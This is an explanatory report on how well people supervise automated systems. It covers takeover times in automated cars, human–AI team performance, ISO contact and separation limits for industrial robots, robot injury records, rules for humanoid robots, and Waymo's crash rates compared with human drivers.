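The damage seemed worst when automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing the action. A plausible explanation is that someone who still chooses each action has to keep track of what is happening. Among experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two experiments contributed to it. Jamieson and Skraaning have a broader doubt, because they consider complex workplaces essentially unpredictable.

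### Taking over a car

Most of the recent experiments on supervision concern cars. Some test SAE level 2 systems, and others test level 3 systems, which let the driver do something else until the car signals them to take over. Experimenters usually put volunteers in a driving simulator, let the car drive for a while, and then present an obstacle or a takeover request. They measure the time until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

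*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 90 metres. Averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer when holding a device such as a phone, and 0.29 seconds longer when doing a visual task such as reading with their hands free.

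Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. A car that allows only the average takeover time therefore gives many drivers too little. But drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when the experiment gave them more time, so a slow takeover may just mean that the driver had no need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Drivers also need more time to get a car under control than to touch the brake. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and listed experiments that recommended how much warning a driver needs. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and, on average, allowed about 2.7 seconds for the driver's first deliberate action and another 6 seconds to complete the takeover safely. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds of warning,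 but one of the earliest found that drivers given that long still understood the traffic around them poorly.

Understanding the traffic may not be enough for a driver to take over well from an automated car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2025 paper, cites an experiment in which drivers' awareness beforehand had no significant effect on how well they took over, while mental stress made them do worse.

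Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 systems. The drivers decided for themselves when to intervene. The study analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned manoeuvres such as turns. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged, so they were evidently paying some attention.

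But the danger often grew after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated how long the two cars would have taken to collide if neither had changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

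Drivers may still have been right to intervene, since brakes take time to work and the gap was already shrinking. The data contain only takeovers, so they can't show how many hazards drivers missed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on how closely drivers watch the road as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away much more often when the system was on. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other tasks while the car drove were less aware of their surroundings than in manual driving.

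### Checking what a robot has already checked

A supervisor with plenty of time can still miss things. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects it found in red, but the researchers had made the marks themselves. They marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the pictures, but left 5 of the 24 defects in the last quarter unmarked.

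People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.30. Both groups spent about the same time on each picture, examined nearly the whole board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot paid less attention to what they were looking at, because the robot had been right for so long. A manager could not detect this kind of complacency by checking whether inspectors had looked over each board.

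The evidence is modest because the comparison depends on five defects and a small group of students, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of AI teammates on people's effort varied in later experiments reported in *Idle Minds*.

The less attentive inspectors were still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, or 94.8%, while people working alone found about 80%. If nobody removed a correct mark, the robot and a person together found 94.3 defects, or about 98%. If the person had been as attentive as someone working alone, they would have found about 99%. Complacency therefore left roughly one more defect in a hundred undetected, which might be acceptable for a toy but not for a pacemaker.

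### When a person and an AI do worse together

The circuit-board inspectors could add to the robot's findings. A person who can also reject the machine's correct answers may make the result worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the 370 resulting differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. So in a typical experiment, giving the whole task to the better of the two would have produced a better result.

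The average hides a sharp divide. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

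In nearly all the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong. Those who are worse than the AI accept some of its mistakes and overrule some of its correct answers. If so, people are least able to supervise a machine when it outperforms them, which is often the reason for using it.

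These were mostly experiments on decision aids, not robots. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as "real" or "fake". In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, people and machines together did better than either alone by 0.19, but the gain was not statistically significant. The experiments help show whether a supervisor can tell good machine decisions from bad ones, but they provide little evidence on whether the supervisor could stop a moving robot in time.

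Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their first analysis in *AutoAnalysis* to cover generative AI, which was rare in the earlier experiments. They used AI agents to find studies and extract the data, and had 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches their first analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

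The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI models they tested are probably older than today's best. Newer models are likely to be better than people at more tasks, and the 2024 results suggest that letting a person make the final decision reduces accuracy most on such tasks.

Combining people and machines can still work well if they make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. The doctors and the models made different mistakes, which cancelled each other out. Pooling several answers prevents any single participant from turning a correct answer into a wrong one, which can happen when one person is able to overrule the machine.

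### Calculating what a supervisor is worth

A supervisor prevents some accidents but also intervenes when nothing is wrong. The benefit is roughly

net benefit = dangerous errors × detection rate × share stopped in time × cost of an accident − false interventions × cost of each

Suppose a robot performs 10,000 actions, and 10 of them would cause an accident if nobody intervened. The supervisor notices 80% of these 10 and stops half of those in time, which prevents 4 accidents. They also stop the robot unnecessarily in 1% of the other actions, or about 100 times. If one accident is as bad as 100 unnecessary stops, preventing 4 accidents is worth 400 stops, so the net benefit is worth about 300 stops. The table varies these invented numbers to show which ones matter.

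| Situation | Accidents prevented | Unnecessary stops | Net benefit, in stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 100 | 300 |
| Supervisor notices only 60% of errors | 3 | 100 | 200 |
| Supervisor notices 80% but stops only a tenth of those in time | 0.8 | 100 | −20 |
| Robot makes 1 error instead of 10; supervisor notices 60% and stops half of those | 0.3 | 100 | −70 |
| Same, with a tenth as many unnecessary stops | 0.3 | 10 | 20 |

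The fourth row illustrates Bainbridge's irony. The robot is ten times safer, but the supervisor has fewer accidents to prevent, is less attentive, and now costs more than they save. The workplace is still much safer than in the first row, with 0.7 accidents instead of 6.

The result also depends on how bad an accident is. If an accident is as bad as 10,000 stops because someone could die, the supervisor in the fourth row has a net benefit of 2,900. Even a poor supervisor may then be worth having if unnecessary stops are harmless, but on a motorway sudden braking can itself cause a crash. The calculation leaves out the supervisor's wages, and it treats detection and time as independent, although a supervisor who notices a problem late has less time to stop it. The share stopped in time resembles the override probability p in Flip-Team.

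### Remedies and their measured effects

Warnings help supervisors respond sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who received a takeover request responded 0.58 seconds sooner than drivers who had to notice the hazard themselves. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to either sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, though only a few studies made these comparisons. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts reduce takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays by 14.8%. Its estimate for alerts is far larger than the reduction Zhang and colleagues found, which was about a fifth of their average takeover time. Both analyses support using alerts, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

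A warning helps only if the machine detects the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. She wanted automation to fail obviously and to monitor its own unusual corrections.

Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the warning to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over and add a safety margin. If it predicts 4 seconds and adds 6, it has to warn the driver 10 seconds before it reaches its limit, which at 120 kilometres per hour is about 330 metres away. This only works for limits the car can foresee, such as the end of a mapped road. If the warning comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

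To predict a slow response, the car must monitor the driver. Liang and colleagues consider steering and pedal sensors well tested. The driver's gaze, tracked by cameras, strongly predicts slow responses, but the cameras are less well tested and work worse in poor light or when something blocks their view. Predicting slow responses is useful, but it does not show how many accidents a camera would prevent.

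Practice clearly helps in the short term, as Zhang and colleagues found that drivers resumed control 1.00 second faster the second time than the first. Part of that gain may have come from expecting another request. The second takeover was also often in the same session, so the result doesn't show how long the skill lasts. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

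Another remedy is to keep the person involved in decisions. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues) cites a 2002 experiment on supervising several drones, in which people performed best when the automation asked for their consent before acting. They did worse without help, and also when they could only veto its planned actions. But the meta-analysis of 18 experiments found no level of automation that was best in general. Asking for consent also takes time, and people who approve many requests in a row may stop reading them.

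Adaptive automation gives the machine more work when the person is busy and less when they are not. In experiments that Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. These results support giving help mainly when the workload is high, but people may not accept it then. In another study she cites, operators let the computer assign most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Operators also need to know which tasks the computer has taken over, or they may wrongly assume that it is dealing with a problem.

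Dividing the task in advance avoids some of these problems, because the person does part of the work instead of checking all of it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the system working alone was not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work did significantly better than those that didn't, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways. With a robot, dividing the work could mean that a person handles the awkward components all day and stays in practice, instead of watching the robot until it drops one.

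None of these remedies gives a person enough time when a failure unfolds within a few seconds. Bainbridge thought that a system that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

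## Contact limits and injury records where people and robots share a workplace

A robot arm can strike the person beside it in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to notice a fault and press stop. Factories therefore use the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge recommended for fast failures. The robot either stops before it can touch anyone or moves gently enough that a collision does little harm, and engineers can calculate the necessary distance or speed in advance. Injury records show how safe people are in practice, and they include injuries unrelated to collisions.

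### Fences, stops and gentle contact

The main international rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, whose current edition came out in February 2025. Its first part covers the robot and its second part covers the installation, which a specialist firm called an integrator usually carries out. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave no details of how to implement them. ISO supplied the details in 2016 in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved most of them into the standard. The table describes these four methods and the traditional one, fencing.

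| Method | What happens when a person comes close | What directs the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fencing | The fence keeps the person out, and opening its gate stops the robot | The program |
| Monitored stop | The robot stops and stays still until the person leaves | The program |
| Hand guiding | The person holds the arm and moves it | The person |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot slows down as the person approaches and stops if they come too close | The program, at a speed that depends on the person's distance |
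| Power and force limiting | The robot may keep moving and touch the person, but only within limits on force and pressure | The program, within those limits |

In the new edition, the monitored stop has become a general safety function called monitored standstill, which leaves three collaborative methods. ISO (2025) has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, the tool, the workpieces and the program. The same light, slow arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife, so buying a cobot doesn't make a workplace safe.

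Only hand guiding lets the person direct the arm. With a monitored stop or separation monitoring, a worker can stop the robot by walking up to it, but the integrator and the employer choose the distance at which it reacts. The new edition also sets conditions for activating remote control and rules on the priority of local control. It requires integrators to assess cyber threats too, since an intruder who switched off the safety functions could endanger workers.

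### Keeping a safe distance

To be still by the time a person reaches it, a robot must start reacting while the person is far enough away. ISO calls the minimum distance needed the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) give the formula for it, a sum of six distances, in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*.

In this example, a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the standard's simplified calculation.

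| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's movement while it brakes | 0.5 (average speed) × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Error in measuring the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 |
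| Error in measuring the robot's position | About 0.0001 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **1.40** |

The robot's position error is negligible, typically about a tenth of a millimetre according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*. The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.4-metre separation distance. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the robot stopped, so that distance would not protect them.

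The distance shrinks quickly if the robot slows down. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot stops in half the time and needs only 0.88 metres. The standard therefore allows the distance to vary with the speeds of the robot and the person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. If the inner field extended 1.4 metres from the robot and the outer field 2.4 metres, the robot would work at full speed while the person stayed beyond 2.4 metres, work at half speed when they were 1.9 metres away, and stop when they were inside 1.4 metres.

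Slowing robots down reduces output, sometimes without protecting anyone. Most scanners can't distinguish a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest using thermal cameras to tell them apart and letting machines come closer to the robot than people. The cameras detected an operator up to 4 metres away. But the system could mistake a person for a machine, because clothing, helmets and goggles hide body heat and make a fully covered worker harder to recognise.

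### How fast a robot may hit a hand

Power and force limiting suits work in which people and robots can't stay a metre apart. The calculation starts from the force a body part can take before it hurts and works back to the highest speed at which the robot may hit it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives this speed from a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring.

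When the robot hits the body part, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment. If the robot arrives at speed v, the energy that has gone into the spring is v² / (2 × (1/m_R + 1/m_H)), where m_R is the robot's moving mass and m_H that of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the permitted speed:

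v = F × √((1/m_R + 1/m_H) / k)

For the back of the hand, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) gives a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and limits of 280 newtons for a brief impact and 140 for a sustained squeeze. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's mass as half of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 14 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load counts as 8 kilograms. If the hand's effective mass is 0.6 kilograms and it is free to move, the permitted speed is

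280 × √((1/8 + 1/0.6) / 75,000) ≈ 1.4 metres per second

A hand caught against a table can't recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy object and 1/m_H becomes zero. With the lower force limit, the permitted speed is

140 × √((1/8) / 75,000) ≈ 0.18 metres per second

The robot therefore has to move at about an eighth of the speed wherever it could trap a hand. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but does not change the masses in the calculation. In this example, the ISO calculation would allow 0.68 metres per second. By the same model, the force on a trapped hand at that speed would be about 530 newtons, nearly four times the limit. They recommend the stricter calculation, which seems right wherever the arm passes close to a hard surface. The model also treats the robot as a coasting mass, but a real arm has motors, so it must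 also detect the contact and stop pushing.

Several of the inputs are rough. Zanella and colleagues say that the standard's estimate of the robot's mass is often too high, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but too low in some poses, which allows an unsafe speed. The body's effective mass depends on posture. For a thigh it is 75 kilograms, the weight of a whole body, because a standing person can't pull their leg away. Contact area matters too, because the body also has a pressure limit. If pressure is the tighter limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, while a narrow tool or a sharp workpiece reduces it.

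Because of such uncertainties, the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures in the finished application. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs and think it may discourage firms from using collaborative robots where close contact isn't necessary. For fast work, separation monitoring or a fence will often be better.

### Where the pain limits come from

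The pressure limits come from a study in which University of Mainz researchers used an algometer, a device that presses slowly on the skin, to measure the pressure at which pain began at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. They tested only slow contact. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force or pressure, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. The limits for blunt contact came from a literature survey and were meant to be preliminary, but the 2025 edition kept all the limits unchanged.

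*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports pinching and impact tests on 112 healthy volunteers of working age, 68 men and 44 women. For slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pressed a metal or foam block into the body at 1 millimetre per second, and the volunteer released it with a hand switch as soon as it hurt slightly. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds to keep them from tensing up before each blow. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to vital nerves.

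None of the volunteers was injured. With blunt contact, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in slow pinching, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. The standard sets the impact limit at twice the pinching limit, which is therefore reasonable on average but too high for some parts of the body. For the back of the hand, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 150 newtons for pinching and 250 for impact, close to the existing 140 and 280.

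A collision within the limits can still hurt. Behrens and colleagues set theirs at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, the same percentile the standard uses for its pressure limits, so about three-quarters of people like their volunteers would feel pain before the force reached the limit. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports another experiment in which pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and became unbearable above them. However, earlier studies suggest that bruising or swelling from blunt contact begins at about three times the force at which pain begins, so a robot that hurts someone slightly is still unlikely to injure them.

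The limits also depend on the assumed mix of men and women. Men had higher thresholds than women at many places on the body. In the fitted model, men's threshold for a blunt impact on the shoulder muscle is about 1.7 times women's. Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70% male, so those limits protect women less well, and a factory that employs mostly women would need lower ones.

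The Mainz data have also been questioned. A control group of eleven people, tested with the same kind of block, had much lower thresholds than the Mainz volunteers. On the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 49 newtons per square centimetre in the control group and 335 in the Mainz study. The control group is too small to replace the Mainz study of 100 people, but results from a separate study of 90 men were much closer to the control group's. Some of the standard's pressure limits may therefore be too high.

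None of these experiments included children, frail older people or anyone with a relevant medical condition. That fits the scope of ISO 10218, which covers working adults in places closed to the public and excludes healthcare and machines that lift people. A care home could not rely on these limits to protect its residents from a lifting robot.

### Deaths and injuries on record

US records suggest that robots rarely kill workers. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Larry Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. This often happened during maintenance, when fences don't protect technicians because they have to work inside them.

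*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports that employers filed with the US safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, many of which resulted in finger amputations, and mobile robots caused 23, which mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures. Employers have to file these reports only for the most serious injuries, such as amputations and those that lead to a hospital stay, so the count leaves out most robot accidents. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes newer hazards in Washington State, where a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company and two other workers were severely injured in robot incidents.

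These counts can't show whether robots make work safer, because they omit the hours people spent near robots and the injuries that robots prevented. To estimate the overall effect, the economists Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared injury rates at US workplaces in areas with different numbers of robots in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024), that increase equals 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers.

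In an earlier version of their paper, Gihleb and colleagues estimated that injuries fell by 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, and found no effect in sectors less exposed to robots. This pattern supports the idea that robots caused the drop. In Germany, where the researchers could follow individuals over time, the same increase in exposure was associated with a 4% reduction in physically intense work and a 5% reduction in disability.

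The US estimate covers robots of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of whether people are safe working beside one. It may reflect substitution more than collaboration, because a robot that takes over a dangerous job behind a fence removes the worker from the danger.

### How a faster pace can offset safer tasks

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied workplaces where people and robots depend on each other all day, using yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker had to miss days of work. SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones.

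Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on the starting mix of severe and minor injuries. A warehouse with 50 severe and 30 minor injuries a year would go from 80 injuries to about 83, with 30 severe and 53 minor. The total falls only if severe injuries were originally at least 1.9 times as common as minor ones. The warehouse would probably still be safer, because a broken bone is worse than a sore wrist. But a minor injury can matter more if it comes from a repeated strain that gets worse over the years, which yearly counts of new injuries would not show.

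The likely explanation is the pace of work. Injuries per hour equal the risk of picking each item multiplied by the number of items picked per hour. If robots bring the shelves to a worker who used to walk to them, the worker carries less and has fewer chances to fall, so each item becomes less risky to pick. But George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that automation can raise productivity two- to fourfold. If the risk per item halves and the worker picks three times as many items an hour, injuries per hour rise by half. At that pace, the risk per item would have to fall by two-thirds to keep injuries per hour from rising.

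Faster work also leaves less time to recover between movements, and a worker who no longer walks repeats the same few movements more often. The SuchScience summary links the minor injuries to repetitive tasks and higher productivity demands during peak periods. The link to automation is still only an association, since warehouses may differ in other ways when Amazon automates them.

OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites union researchers' figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2019, 54% more than at its other sites. It also cites a warehouse in Tracy, California, where the rate of serious injuries nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. These figures appear to contradict the 40% reduction, but comparing two groups of warehouses in one year can't separate the effect of robots from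 that of size, location or the goods handled, and Tracy is a single site. The sources may also define serious injuries differently. If the union figures include people who moved to lighter duties without missing work, some of those injuries would count as minor in Burtch and colleagues' study.

The employer can prevent some of this harm by setting a slower pace, rotating people between tasks or adding breaks during peak periods. Even a perfect safety stop would not prevent these injuries, because they happen without anything hitting the worker. The injured workers may have full authority to stop a robot that comes too close but no say in how many items they must pick.

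### Robots that fall over without power

Engineers can usually make an industrial arm safe by stopping it and cutting the power to its motors while brakes hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. If someone presses an emergency stop that cuts the power, the robot may fall on them, and a 1.7-metre-tall robot can hit a person standing more than 1.5 metres away. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still.

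A safer way to stop a legged robot is to keep the power on while it steps into a stable position or crouches. But this works only if the robot's balance software works, whereas cutting the power to a robot arm does not depend on the software that moves it. The person who presses the button still has the authority to stop the legged robot but has to rely on the robot to carry out the stop.

The safe distance is also harder to calculate for a robot that walks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examined where to place a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when someone breaks them. For a fixed machine, the distance is the person's walking speed times the total stopping time, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 0.2 metres,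 the distance is 1 metre.

A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride, and it may be walking towards the person. If it takes 1.5 seconds to stop and could approach at 0.5 metres per second for that whole time, the distance becomes (1.6 + 0.5) × 1.5 + 0.2, or about 3.4 metres. To account for this, the study restricts the robot's route and speed and uses the longest stopping time measured. It presents the result as a cautious estimate and does not claim that the complete robot meets certified safety levels.

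Some companies already use self-balancing robots at industrial sites, but no published ISO standard yet covers the risks of their mobility. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not cover mobility risks, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. This first part will cover only the robots themselves, and it excludes robots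 in homes and robots that a person steers remotely. A second part, on installing the robots in a workplace, is to follow.

### What European law requires

Manufacturers can sell machines without following ISO standards, but they must obey the law, which in the European Union has been the 2006 Machinery Directive. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) describes the robot standard as one voluntary way to meet the directive's safety requirements. Once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that manufacturers who follow it have met the requirements it covers. European standards bodies must withdraw any conflicting national standards by March 2027.

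The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will still have to assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it. If the machine shares a space with people, they will have to consider the psychological stress of working with it as well as the risk of contact. They must also protect safety-related control systems against tampering. An independent body will have to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour. The robot standard's European annex still refers to the old directive, so following the standard does not by itself show that a robot meets the new requirements.

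The regulation also divides control over autonomous mobile machines. Where such a machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to receive information from it remotely and to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisory function may not allow anything else, so the supervisor can't use it to direct the machine's ordinary work.

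## Safety records of driverless cars and surgical robots

Factory injury counts seldom give a rate because they leave out the hours people spend near robots. Cars record their mileage, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile. Several US cities also have three arrangements running side by side: people drive themselves, people supervise a car that steers and controls its own speed (SAE level 2), and taxis drive with nobody at the wheel (level 4), with remote staff assisting when a car signals for help. The driverless service Waymo has a detailed record and crashes far less often than human drivers. The evidence on supervised cars is much weaker.

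### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
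|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over that distance, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a death or serious injury, and Waymo's cars had about 3. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and they cover injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo car.

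Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. They also raise the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles.

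The correction for unreported crashes explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Without it, the human benchmark for injuries would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two outcomes have no such correction, and their differences are at least as large.

Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and the benchmark predicts 404. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Waymo doesn't say who was at fault, and even a well-driven car can't always avoid being hit from behind.

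*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars. The comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that files crash reports. Its results on intersections and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's, but this method can't measure how often cars crash.

### Checks by insurers

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers cleaned up the reports that companies filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a person would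 probably have reported only 22% of these to the police.

Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these more serious crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same difference as in Waymo's own analysis.

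In the IIHS results, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on relatively few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but it counts only injury crashes, while the IIHS figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is also very high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have similar rates in both cities, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

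IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage because companies have to report crashes but not miles. No other company volunteers its driverless mileage. The study covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo's cars have now driven. It confirms that Waymo's method gives reasonable results for injuries, but nobody outside the company has yet checked the newer data as thoroughly.

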